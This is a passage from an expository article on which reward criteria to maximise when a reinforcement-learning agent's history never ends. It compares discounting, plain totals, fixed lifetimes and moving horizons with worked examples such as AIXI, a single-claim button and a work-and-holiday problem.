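# Undiscounted, average and summable rewards for agents whose history never ends

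## Agents, endless histories and the question of what to add up

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. If the interaction stops after a known number of steps, the obvious quantity to maximise is the sum of the rewards. If it never stops, that sum may be infinite for good and bad agents alike, so researchers have to choose something else for the agent to maximise. Most researchers discount, which means that they give later rewards less weight. Several other scores don't use discounting, and they give different rankings of agents.

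### The setting

In each cycle of interaction, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a game. While two coins are in the air, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 of them will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, a guess of 1 is right half the time and either other guess a quarter of the time, so the best player always guesses 1. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, the best guess is 2.

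The rest of the theory builds on four definitions, which Kim and Lee (2026) state compactly in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. A history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives, for every history, the probability of each possible next action. An environment is a rule that gives, for every history and action, the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The probability of any history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The value of a policy is the expectation of some score, meaning its average over all possible histories weighted by their probabilities, but the choice of score remains open.

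The environment here need not be a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action, though much of reinforcement learning assumes one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops that assumption. Its environments may depend on the whole history, hide part of their state, and contain traps from which no later action can rescue the agent. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the loss of an arm as an everyday example of irreversible damage. Traps matter for the choice of score because a score that depends only on the distant future treats a recoverable mistake very differently from a permanent one.

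An agent that knows which environment it is in can find the best policy by calculation. If it doesn't know, it can use a mixture, which is a list of possible environments, each weighted by its initial plausibility. Suppose the player of the coin game gives weight 0.9 to fair coins and 0.1 to coins with heads on both sides. On the first toss, guessing 1 has an expected reward of 0.45 and guessing 2 has 0.325. If two heads come up, Bayes' rule raises the weight on two-headed coins to about 0.31. The expected reward is then about 0.48 for guessing 2 and about 0.35 for guessing 1, so the player switches to 2. The mixture is itself an environment in the sense just defined, so the same definition of value applies whether or not the agent knows its environment.

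AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised around 2000, takes this idea to its limit. Its mixture contains every computable environment. Each environment conventionally has a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit halves the weight (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). In each cycle AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return under that mixture. No computer can run it, since K is uncomputable, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. The definition also leaves "return" undefined. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, observe that when a task has no finite length, the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution, and that someone must choose how to weigh them. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic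 Intelligence*, regards the choice of how far ahead the agent looks as the only significant arbitrariness left in the model.

### Two agents

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, uses two agents to show why the choice matters. The first immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle and does so in every cycle. The second spends 90 cycles trying things out, earning an average of 0.1 per cycle, then discovers the best behaviour and earns 1 in every cycle after that.

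| Cycles completed | Total, steady agent | Total, exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 19 |
| 162 | 81 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 919 |

After 100 cycles the steady agent is far ahead. Their totals are equal at cycle 162, and from then on the explorer's lead grows by half a point per cycle without end.

The explorer is ahead at all but finitely many moments, but it is the better choice only if the agents run long enough. The rewards can be chosen to make it overtake the steady agent as late as one likes. In an earlier version of the example, Legg and Hutter gave the steady agent 0.9 per cycle and the explorer 0.2 for 80 cycles, then 1. The explorer catches up only at cycle 640, so the steady agent is the better choice for anyone who switches the machine off at cycle 500. Even after 1,000 cycles, the explorer leads by just 936 to 900.

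### Sums that settle and sums that do not

To compare such agents over an endless history one needs a few terms from the theory of limits.

A sequence of numbers converges to a value if it eventually stays within any chosen margin of that value. Rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give running totals of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which converge to 1. Rewards of 1/2 in every cycle give running totals that diverge, because they eventually pass every bound. The total can also pass every bound when the rewards shrink toward zero, as it does for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, …, although it takes more than 12,000 cycles to reach 9.

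A sequence can also oscillate, moving back and forth without ever settling. A running total of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot do this, because it never goes down. (With negative rewards it could. The rewards +1, −1, +1, −1 give totals of 1, 0, 1, 0.) The running average, which is the total so far divided by the number of cycles so far, can go down. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … it converges to 1/2. In Hutter's example of an average that never settles, the runs double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s, and so on. Each run is therefore long enough to reverse the change made by the run before it. The average is 1/3 at the end of each run of 0s. At the end of successive runs of 1s it is 1, then 5/7, then 21/31, approaching 2/3.

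Such a sequence has no limit, but it has a limit inferior of 1/3 and a limit superior of 2/3. These are the lowest and highest values that the sequence keeps returning to, either exactly or ever more closely. Early values don't affect either one, so the average of 1 after the first cycle does not raise the limit superior. Both always exist for a bounded sequence, and they are equal if and only if the sequence converges.

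The last distinction is between a maximum and a supremum. A maximum is the largest member of a collection. A supremum is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and it need not belong to the collection. Hutter describes an agent with two actions, call them waiting and pressing a button. Only the first press earns a reward, which is (k − 1)/k if the press comes in cycle k. Pressing in cycle 4 produces the rewards 0, 0, 0, 3/4, 0, 0, …. The possible totals are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Their supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, so there is no maximum. Theorists define the optimal value of an environment as a supremum over policies, and an optimal policy as one that attains it. If values are bounded, the optimal value always exists, but an optimal policy may not.

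### Discounting, and the complaint against it

Discounting fixes both the infinite sums and the lack of optimal policies. A discount sequence is a list of non-negative weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, …, one per cycle, with a finite sum. The agent multiplies each reward by its weight before adding. Because no reward exceeds 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed the sum of the weights. According to Leike, if rewards are also bounded and there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, every environment has an optimal policy.

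The usual choice is geometric weights, γₖ = γᵏ, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles ahead and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles ahead. Geometric weights are easy to calculate with, and they make the future look the same from every cycle because the weight falls by the same factor each time. They also give the button problem an answer. At γ = 0.95, the agent should press in the fifth cycle, because after that the discount outweighs the gain from waiting.

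Hutter measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon. In cycle k, this is the smallest h for which Γₖ₊ₕ is at most half of Γₖ, where Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + … is the weight that remains from cycle k onwards. Roughly half of the remaining weight therefore lies within the next h cycles. For geometric weights the horizon is ln(1/2)/ln γ, rounded up, which is 14 cycles at γ = 0.95. Other authors use different thresholds. Leike, for example, replaces the half with an arbitrarily small share ε, and for ε = 0.01 the same agent has a horizon of 90 cycles. Whatever the threshold, the horizon under geometric weights does not change as the agent ages.

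Hutter objects that for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a larger one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The problem can be stated more exactly using Legg's agents. If each agent's discounted sum is divided by the total weight, the steady agent's constant reward of 0.5 scores 0.5, and the explorer scores 0.1 + 0.9γ⁹⁰. The explorer therefore wins only if γ⁹⁰ exceeds 4/9, which requires γ above about 0.991. At γ = 0.95 it scores only 0.11, because its endless run of perfect rewards contributes just 0.01.

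No single γ below 1 is high enough for the explorer to win however long its exploration lasts. Raising γ to 0.999 is enough when exploration lasts 90 cycles. If it lasts N cycles, the explorer wins only if γᴺ exceeds 4/9, which fails for γ = 0.999 once N reaches 811. In general, the steady agent wins once exploration lasts longer than about 1.17 effective horizons. An agent built for unknown environments cannot know in advance which N it will meet.

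The complaint is weaker against weights that are not geometric. With γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), the remaining weight Γₖ is 1/k, which halves between cycle k and cycle 2k, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age. An agent with these weights would turn down a 90-cycle exploration in its first cycle but accept the same offer from cycle 73 onwards. Legg and Hutter find this growing horizon attractive, and note that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. Still, the weights express a preference about time that comes from the designer, not the task. The undiscounted criteria are meant to avoid that preference, or at least to put it somewhere easier to defend.

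### The candidates

- The plain total counts every reward at full weight and ranks policies by the expected sum, even if that sum is infinite.
- A fixed lifetime replaces the endless history with its first m cycles, and the agent maximises the expected total over those.
- A moving horizon has the agent maximise, in every cycle, the expected total of the next h rewards, so that the end point recedes as the agent advances.
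- A random end lets the history stop at a time the agent does not know, and the score is the expected total up to that time.
- The long-run average divides the total over the first m cycles by m and lets m grow. If the result never settles, one can use the lower or the upper average, which are its limit inferior and limit superior.
- A bounded total keeps the plain sum but admits only environments in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1, the restriction behind the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence.

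## The plain total: infinite sums, ties and best policies that do not exist

The plain total works well when rewards eventually stop. In an endless history, it can fail because many policies have the same infinite total, because the positive and negative rewards have no well-defined sum, or because every policy has a finite total but no policy's total is the highest.

### Infinite totals

An agent that earns 0.1 in every cycle and an agent that earns 1 in every cycle both have an infinite total, so the plain total ranks them equal. It also ranks Legg's exploring agent equal to his steady one, and both equal to an agent that sits idle for a million cycles before it earns anything. Jonsson (2017) observes in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* that a policy's total is typically infinite without discounting, so such ties are normal.

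Uncertainty creates more ties, because when rewards are never negative, any chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite. A policy that is certain to get a reward of 1 forever ties with one that has a one-in-a-million chance of getting 0.1 forever and otherwise falls into a trap with no reward. AIXI becomes indifferent among all policies, because its mixture gives positive weight to an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle whatever the agent does, so every policy has an infinite expected total. Experience doesn't break the ties, because for any history so far the mixture also contains an environment that produces exactly that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever.

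Infinite total costs cause no problem if only bad policies have them. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe a robot on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, and costs end at the goal. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so minimizing the plain total sends the robot to the goal. Discounting can lead to the wrong choice. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so minimizing the discounted total keeps the robot at 0.

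Requiring every policy to have a finite total is a strong condition, however. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) proves that, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the condition forces the expected reward to be zero in every state to which the agent is certain to return. The agent eventually visits only such states, so its expected reward is eventually zero at every step. Lee and Ryu point out that recent reinforcement learning for large language models meets the condition, because the model receives one finite reward at the end of each output.

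If policies keep earning forever, we can compare their running totals instead of their final ones. One policy overtakes another if, from some cycle on, its expected running total stays ahead. In Jonsson's formal version, a reward sequence u is at least as good as v if the limit inferior of the lead, (u₁ − v₁) + … + (u_T − v_T), is at least 0 as T grows. Earning 1 forever then beats earning 0.1 forever, and Legg's explorer beats the steady agent because it leads from cycle 163 onwards. But this rule leaves some pairs unranked. Jonsson's example, rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, compares 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … with 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The lead is +1/2 after every odd cycle and −1/2 after every even one, so neither sequence is at least as good as the other, and an agent that must choose between them has no overtaking-optimal policy. Averaging the lead over time makes this pair a tie, and under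 this less strict rule, every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy. According to Jonsson, no explicit rule can rank all pairs of sequences of 0s and 1s while also treating a sequence as better whenever one of its rewards is raised and as equally good when two of its rewards are swapped.

### Rewards of both signs

If rewards can be negative, the running total can oscillate, as it does for +1, −1, +1, −1, …, and a policy that produces these rewards has no defined value. Overtaking doesn't rank it against a policy that earns 1/2 once and nothing more, because the difference between their running totals alternates between +1/2 and −1/2.

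To define the total, Lee and Ryu add up the positive rewards and, separately, the sizes of the negative ones. Neither sum can decrease, so each has a limit, possibly an infinite one. The value is the positive sum minus the negative sum. If both are infinite, this difference is undefined. Lee and Ryu exclude that case by assuming that both sums are finite for every policy and starting state.

The assumption excludes policies for which both sums are infinite, even if their expected running totals settle. Consider a policy that is equally likely to earn +1 every cycle forever or −1 every cycle forever. Its expected running total is 0 after every cycle, but giving it the value 0 would rank it equal to a policy that certainly earns nothing, although every history it produces has a total of +∞ or −∞.

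Even when rewards involve no chance, the limit of the running totals can be a poor way to compare policies. The rewards 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … have a total of about 0.69. If the agent collects the same rewards in a different order, with two positive ones before each negative one, the total is about 1.04. The plain total is supposed to ignore when rewards arrive, but these two totals differ only because of timing. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that such a series can be reordered to total any number, so an agent that controls the order has no best policy.

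The AIXI setting avoids these problems by keeping rewards between 0 and 1. A designer can convert rewards between −1 and 1 to this range by adding 1 to each and halving the result. Over a fixed number of cycles, or under a discount sequence, this never changes which of two policies has the higher value. In an endless undiscounted history, however, a policy whose rewards were +1, −1, +1, −1, … now receives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose total is infinite. The policy now has a value, but it ties with every other policy that has an infinite total.

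### One claim and no best time to make it

In the button problem, which Hutter devised and Wyeth and Hutter restate in more general terms, the total reward is always finite and never oscillates. In each cycle the agent either waits or claims, and only its first claim earns a reward, which is 1 − 1/t in cycle t. The total is therefore always below 1, so allowing only environments with bounded totals would not exclude this problem.

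No policy is optimal here, even if randomised policies are allowed. Until the first claim there is only one possible history, in which the agent has waited and received nothing. A policy therefore amounts to a list of probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, where pₜ is the probability that the first claim comes in cycle t. These add up to at most 1, and any remainder is the probability that the agent never claims. The value of the policy is

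V = p₁(1 − 1/1) + p₂(1 − 1/2) + p₃(1 − 1/3) + ….

If every pₜ is 0, then V = 0. Otherwise some pₛ is positive, and V falls short of p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … by at least pₛ/s, so V is at most 1 − pₛ/s. Every policy therefore has a value below 1. But the policy of claiming in cycle t has the value 1 − 1/t, which approaches 1 as t grows, so the supremum is 1 and no policy attains it.

Delaying the claim by one cycle improves any policy that might claim. Claiming in cycle t + 1 instead of t gains 1/(t(t + 1)), which is small for large t but never zero. Overtaking also ranks the later claim higher, since its total stays ahead from cycle t + 1 onwards.

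Repeating the improvement gives a sequence of policies that claim in cycles 1, 2, 3, 4, …, each with a higher value than the one before. In any particular cycle, say the 50th, all but the first 50 of these policies wait. The sequence therefore converges, cycle by cycle, to the policy that always waits, which earns 0. Hutter arrives at the same policy by letting a known lifetime grow without bound, and comments that immortal agents are lazy.

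The agent can also end up there without passing through a series of policies, by choosing each action well. Suppose that in every cycle it works out the supremum of what it could still earn after each action. That supremum is 1 after waiting and 1 − 1/t after claiming in cycle t. Waiting is strictly better in every cycle, so an agent that always takes the better action waits forever and earns nothing.

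A milder form of this appears in much simpler environments. Lee and Ryu give a Markov decision process in which the agent can leave a certain state for a reward of 1 or stay there for a reward of 0. Leaving now is optimal, but staying now and leaving later earns the same total, so staying also looks optimal at every step. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying earns 0. The optimal action values therefore don't determine an optimal policy, even though one exists.

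*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) describes a related gap for average rewards, using an example from Martin Puterman. Policies that choose actions from the current state alone earn either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some whole number i, so none earns 1. A policy that remembers earlier cycles can earn 1. Memory can't help the agent with one claim, because the proof above covers every policy.

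### What goes wrong: continuity

Wyeth and Hutter attribute the missing optimum to a lack of continuity. They replace the sum of rewards with an arbitrary utility function, which assigns a number to every infinite history, and define a policy's value as its expected utility. The plain total is one such function. A utility function is continuous at a history h if a long enough beginning of h nearly fixes the utility. More exactly, the utilities of all histories that share the first n cycles of h have a supremum and an infimum, which is the largest number that none of them falls below, and both must converge to the utility of h as n grows.

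By this criterion, the utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, and this one discontinuity is enough to remove the optimum. That history has utility 0, but after n cycles of waiting the agent can still claim in any later cycle, so the supremum is 1 for every n and does not converge to 0. The function is continuous at every other history the environment can produce, because the utility is fixed once the agent has claimed.

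### Why continuity guarantees an optimal policy

An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter refer to an argument in Lattimore and Hutter (2013), *General Time Consistent Discounting*, for the proof. It is enough to consider deterministic policies, because a randomised policy amounts to choosing a deterministic one at random, so its value is an average of theirs.

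The argument begins with a distance between policies. Lattimore and Hutter set the distance between two policies to e^(−T), where T is the first cycle in which the policies would act differently after some history, so policies that agree for a long time are close. For example, the policy of claiming in cycle 100 is at a distance of e^(−100) from the policy of waiting forever.

With this distance, the set of policies is compact, so every infinite list of policies contains an infinite sublist that converges to some policy. There are only finitely many possible actions in cycle 1, so infinitely many policies on the list must take the same one, and we keep those. Only finitely many histories are possible after one cycle, so there are only finitely many ways to act in cycle 2, and infinitely many of the remaining policies must agree there too. We again keep those, and repeat this for every later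 cycle. The actions that survive in each cycle make up a policy, and taking one policy from each round gives a sublist that converges to it. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best action even in a single cycle, as when an agent can name any positive whole number n and immediately receives 1 − 1/n.

The next step is to show that close policies have close values. The same thinning, applied to histories, shows that a continuous utility function is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every margin ε there is an n such that any two histories with the same first n cycles differ in utility by at most ε. (If there were no such n, then for every n some two histories would agree for n cycles but differ in utility by more than ε. A sublist of these pairs would converge to a single history, and the utility function would be discontinuous there.) Two policies that act alike for the first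 n cycles give every possible beginning of n cycles the same probability, and whatever follows changes the utility by at most ε, so their values differ by at most ε.

It remains to show that an optimal policy exists. Let V* be the supremum of all values, and choose a sequence of policies whose values converge to V*. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy π. Close policies have close values, so the values along the subsequence converge to the value of π. They also converge to V*, so π has value V* and is optimal.

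In the claim-once environment, the argument fails only at the step from close policies to close values. Policies that claim later and later still converge to the policy that waits forever. But claiming in cycle 100 and waiting forever differ in value by 0.99, even though the distance between them as policies is only e^(−100).

Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary. If the first claim paid 1 whenever it came, the total would still be discontinuous at waiting forever, but every policy that is certain to claim would be optimal. Lee and Ryu cite a general result that a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy whenever all totals are finite, continuous or not. This result doesn't cover the claim-once environment, because its payment depends on the cycle number and describing it as a Markov process therefore takes infinitely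 many states. An optimal policy can thus fail to exist when the environment depends on the whole history, as AIXI's may.

### How a discount restores continuity

Suppose the utility is a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, with weights that have a finite sum. If two histories share their first n cycles, their utilities differ by at most Γₙ₊₁, the total weight of the later cycles. This bound is the same for every history, and it shrinks to zero as n grows because the weights have a finite sum. The utility function is therefore continuous, so an optimal policy exists in every environment with finitely many actions, observations and rewards.

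With geometric weights at γ = 0.95, a claim in cycle t has the value 0.95ᵗ(1 − 1/t). This value peaks at about 0.62 in cycle 5 and falls to about 0.006 by cycle 100. Waiting forever still earns 0, but the values of later and later claims now also converge to 0, which removes the jump.

The plain total can also be continuous if the environment makes the tail small. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) required that, for each policy, the expected reward still to come after cycle t vanish as t grows. The claim-once environment meets that condition, because the probability that a fixed policy makes its first claim after cycle t goes to zero. Yet the environment has no optimal policy, so the condition is too weak to support the existence theorem based on it. Their 2013 paper requires the tail to vanish uniformly, meaning that the supremum over all policies of the expected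 reward still to come must go to zero. This corrected condition excludes the claim-once environment, where the supremum is 1 in every cycle because there is always a policy that has yet to claim.

### Would a nearly optimal policy do?

A practical reply is that a nearly optimal policy is good enough. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the supremum. When the supremum is finite, such policies exist for every positive ε, by the definition of a supremum. In the claim-once environment, claiming in any cycle from 1/ε onwards is ε-optimal. For ε = 0.01, the agent can claim in cycle 100 and earn 0.99.

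This is a good answer, at least for choosing a whole policy. The designer must still pick ε, but unlike a horizon, ε is an amount of reward rather than a length of time, and the environment determines how long the agent has to wait. If a claim gave a reward of 1 − 1/√t instead, the same ε of 0.01 would lead the agent to wait until cycle 10,000.

An agent that adopts a new ε-optimal plan in every cycle can wait forever, even though each plan is nearly optimal. In cycle 100, claiming at once is worth 0.99, but a plan to claim in cycle 200 is worth 0.995 and is also within 0.01 of the supremum. In cycle 200, the agent can postpone its claim to cycle 400 for the same reason. To avoid this, it has to choose one plan and keep to it, or follow an extra rule such as claiming as soon as a claim is good enough.

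Holding each action to a stricter standard does not help. The loss of an action is the amount by which it lowers the supremum of the total reward the agent can get. Waiting has zero loss in every cycle, so an agent that waits forever has a total loss of zero, yet it falls short of the supremum by 1. This cannot happen with a continuous utility function, because the expected losses of a policy's actions then add up to exactly its shortfall. An agent that limits its loss to ε/2 in the first cycle, ε/4 in the second and so on is therefore ε-optimal. Near-optimality is thus easy to achieve one action at a time only where an exactly optimal policy exists anyway.

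Lattimore and Hutter warn that ε-optimal policies may not exist when the supremum is infinite. Suppose that a first claim in cycle t gives a reward of 1 in each of the next t cycles. Every deterministic policy has a finite total, but the totals have no upper bound, so no deterministic policy is within a finite distance of the supremum. A randomised policy can have an infinite expected total. For example, a policy could claim in cycle 2 with probability 1/2, in cycle 4 with probability 1/4, in cycle 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so that each possibility contributes 1 to the sum. This policy is optimal by the plain total, but whichever cycle it draws, it receives a finite total and would have received more by claiming one cycle later.

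## Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

The plain total fails because it includes rewards arbitrarily far ahead, so the simplest repair is to count only finitely many. With a fixed lifetime m, the agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ. With a moving horizon h, the agent in cycle k maximises the expected value of rₖ + … + rₖ₊ₕ₋₁, the next h rewards. It takes the first action of its best plan, observes the response, and then makes a new plan that ends one cycle later. In cycle 99, an agent with a lifetime of 100 therefore considers only two more rewards, while an agent with a horizon of 100 considers the next 100.

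Hutter gives one calculation that serves for both. Let Vₖ be the highest expected reward that the agent can still collect from cycle k to the last cycle that counts, given the history so far. Then

Vₖ = the maximum over actions of the expected value of (rₖ + Vₖ₊₁),

and V is 0 after the last cycle that counts. The agent starts at that last cycle, where only one reward is at stake, and works back to the present. With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, ten cycles allow 4¹⁰ histories, or about a million, which a computer can work through easily.

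### The lifetime in the original AIXI

AIXI began as an agent with a finite horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* assumes throughout that the action and percept sets are finite (a percept is an observation and a reward), that rewards are non-negative and bounded, and that the horizon is finite. Hutter made the last assumption mainly because he worried that the limit of an ever longer lifetime might not exist, rather than for computability.

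He assumed that the agent exchanges messages of about 2¹⁶ bits with its environment and lives for about 2³² cycles, which is 136 years at one cycle per second. There are around 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible messages, so the agent has no time to try every action or meet every percept, and it can't rely on seeing exactly the same situation twice.

Hutter is less definite about how to choose m. He says that setting m equal to the agent's lifetime is correct if the lifetime is known, but it usually isn't, because how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. He suggests that any horizon might do if it is large enough and has a short description, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cycles. The description must be short because an arbitrary number with thousands of digits could encode information about the task. He isn't sure whether the choice of m is a marginal matter or a central problem for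 planning in general.

### What a fixed lifetime buys

The total of m rewards between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and m, so every policy has a finite value. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are also only finitely many deterministic policies over m cycles, so at least one of them is optimal. In the example with two actions and two responses, ten cycles allow about 10³⁰⁸ such policies. This argument requires no continuity condition, because nothing after cycle m can change the total.

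The agent also keeps its plans. Suppose it follows a policy that was optimal in cycle 1 and reconsiders in cycle k. The rewards from the first k − 1 cycles are settled, so it looks for the continuation with the highest expected reward from cycle k to cycle m. If some continuation beat the planned one, the agent could have included it in the original policy for use after this history. That policy would have had a higher value in cycle 1, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal. Replanning therefore never gains anything. The agent may still act differently after different observations, as the plan already specifies.

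### What it costs

The first problem is that m is arbitrary. Legg's steady agent has a higher total than his exploring agent for every lifetime below 162 cycles and a lower total for every lifetime above it, and the task gives no reason to choose a lifetime on one side of 162 rather than the other.

In some tasks the choice of horizon makes no difference. If an agent predicts the bits of a sequence, and its guesses don't affect later bits, it does best to guess the most likely next bit each time, whatever its lifetime. Hutter shows that when a task splits into independent episodes, such as games of chess padded with dummy moves to a fixed length, an agent that looks at least one full episode ahead acts the same under every longer horizon. But an agent that looks only one move ahead plays chess very badly, even if it receives rewards for capturing pieces.

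The second drawback is that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives within the first m cycles. With m = 100, fifty rewards of 1 followed by fifty of 0 are worth as much as the same rewards in the opposite order. This is harmless if the agent runs for all 100 cycles. If someone switches it off after cycle 60, the first order has produced a total reward of 50 and the second only 10.

Third, rewards after the agent's fixed lifetime of m cycles don't count. For example, suppose an agent can run a machine normally for a reward of 0.9 per cycle, or push it to its limit for a reward of 1. Pushing it to its limit destroys the machine and ends all further reward. An agent with lifetime m runs the machine normally for m − 1 cycles and destroys it in cycle m. If the history continues, the agent has given up 0.9 per cycle forever for a single gain of 0.1. From cycle m + 1 onwards, all actions tie,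 so the criterion gives the agent no basis for choosing among them.

These drawbacks occur together in the single-claim environment, where claiming in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t and no policy is optimal under the plain total. An agent with lifetime m claims in cycle m and receives 1 − 1/m. For m = 1,000, the reward is 0.999. Claiming in cycle 900 would have given about 0.9989, so the agent waits another hundred cycles to gain about 0.0001 and gets nothing if it stops before claiming. An agent that took this risk into account would have an uncertain lifetime instead of a fixed one.

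### Longer and longer lifetimes

An obvious way to remove the arbitrary lifetime m is to let it grow without bound. Hutter constructs a limit in which the agent may, in each cycle, take any action that is optimal for infinitely many lifetimes. This limit always exists when there are finitely many actions, because at least one of them must be optimal for infinitely many lifetimes. More than one action can qualify. For example, if the agent's first action decides between Jonsson's two alternating reward sequences, both actions qualify, because each sequence has the larger running total at infinitely many lifetimes.

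The limit exists, but it can be a terrible policy. In the claim-once environment, the agent claims later and later as m grows, and the limit is the policy that always waits and earns 0. A lifetime of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cycles avoids this in theory but not in practice, because the agent waits to claim until a cycle whose number has 19,729 digits.

One lost claim reduces the agent's total reward by at most 1, but the loss can be much greater, as in the example for which Hutter coined the phrase "immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l consecutive days may then take l days of holiday. It receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of m days, the best policy is to work for the first s days and rest for the remaining s², where s + s² = m.

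| Lifetime in days | Days of work, all at the start | Days of holiday | Share of days with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Splitting the holiday up would lower the total. For instance, an agent that alternates two days of work with four days of holiday gets a reward on only two thirds of its days. But as the lifetime grows, the first day of holiday comes later and later, without limit, so the limiting agent works forever and never gets a reward. Its total is the worst possible, although alternating work and holiday as above would earn an average of 2/3 per day indefinitely.

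AIXI has the same problem even though it has to learn the rule. Hutter expects it to discover the rule after some experimenting and then behave like an agent that knew it from the start. He conjectures, but does not prove, that the limit gives correct behaviour in environments he calls weakly separable, which roughly means that events far apart in time are only loosely connected. In the holiday environment they are tightly connected, since a reward can depend on work done a million days earlier.

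### A horizon that moves

An agent with a moving horizon of h cycles fails in the claim-once environment for every h of at least 2, even though it never looks more than h cycles ahead and so cannot be influenced by rewards at infinity. The table shows an agent with h = 3.

| Current cycle | Reward for claiming now | Best plan within the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | claim in cycle 3 for 2/3 |
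| 2 | 1/2 | claim in cycle 4 for 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | claim in cycle 5 for 4/5 |
| 4 | 3/4 | claim in cycle 6 for 5/6 |

In every cycle the agent plans to claim two cycles later. When that time comes it has a better plan, so it never claims and its total is 0. A longer horizon only raises the reward it expects. With h = 1,000, the agent expects a total of at least 0.999 in every cycle and still gets nothing. An agent with h = 1 sees only the current reward, so it claims by cycle 2. If it waits in cycle 1, where both actions earn 0, it ends up with 1/2.

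This is called time inconsistency, because the agent ranks the same two options differently at different times although it has learned nothing new. In cycle 1, it values claiming in cycle 3 at 2/3 and claiming in cycle 4 at 0, because cycle 4 lies beyond its horizon. In cycle 2, both options are within the horizon, and claiming in cycle 4 is better. An agent with a fixed lifetime cannot reverse its ranking like this, because it gives each cycle a weight of 1 or 0 according to the cycle's date, which doesn't change as the agent gets older. A moving horizon sets weights by delay instead, so the weight of cycle 4 changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches cycle 2. In his comparison of discounted and average reward, Hutter notes that weights that depend only on delay lead to inconsistent policies unless they are geometric.

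Letting the horizon grow with age doesn't help. An agent that looks at the next k rewards in cycle k never claims from cycle 2 onward, because its window always contains a later and better cycle. The discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)) also give an effective horizon equal to the agent's age, but each weight belongs to a fixed cycle and doesn't change as the agent ages. An agent using these weights claims in cycle 2 and earns 1/2.

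An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can do better. Suppose an agent with h = 3 expects that it would claim in any of cycles 3, 6, 9 and so on if it had not already claimed. In cycles 1 and 2 it waits, because the claim in cycle 3 is within its horizon and gives a larger reward. In cycle 3 it expects that if it waits, it will not claim until cycle 6, which is beyond its horizon and so counts for nothing. It therefore claims and receives 2/3. But the expectation of claiming in cycles 2, 5, 8 and so on is equally self-consistent, and it leads the agent to claim in cycle 2 for only 1/2. The criterion doesn't determine which expectation the agent should have.

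Moving horizons are nevertheless common in practice. Chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead and add an estimate of the final position's value to stand in for the rest of the game. The agent with one claim would keep waiting even with such an estimate, because any reasonable estimate for a position in which the claim is still available would be almost 1.

Inconsistency can even be useful. The agent with the fragile machine and a horizon of at least two cycles always plans to destroy it in the last cycle within its horizon. That cycle is always in the future, so the machine runs forever at 0.9 per cycle. In the holiday environment, an agent with a horizon of 110 days never works for more than 11 days in a row, because 11 days of work allow 121 days of holiday, which is longer than its horizon. Whether a moving horizon produces good behaviour depends on whether what the agent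 keeps postponing is good or bad, which the horizon does not determine.

### Hibbard's finite universe

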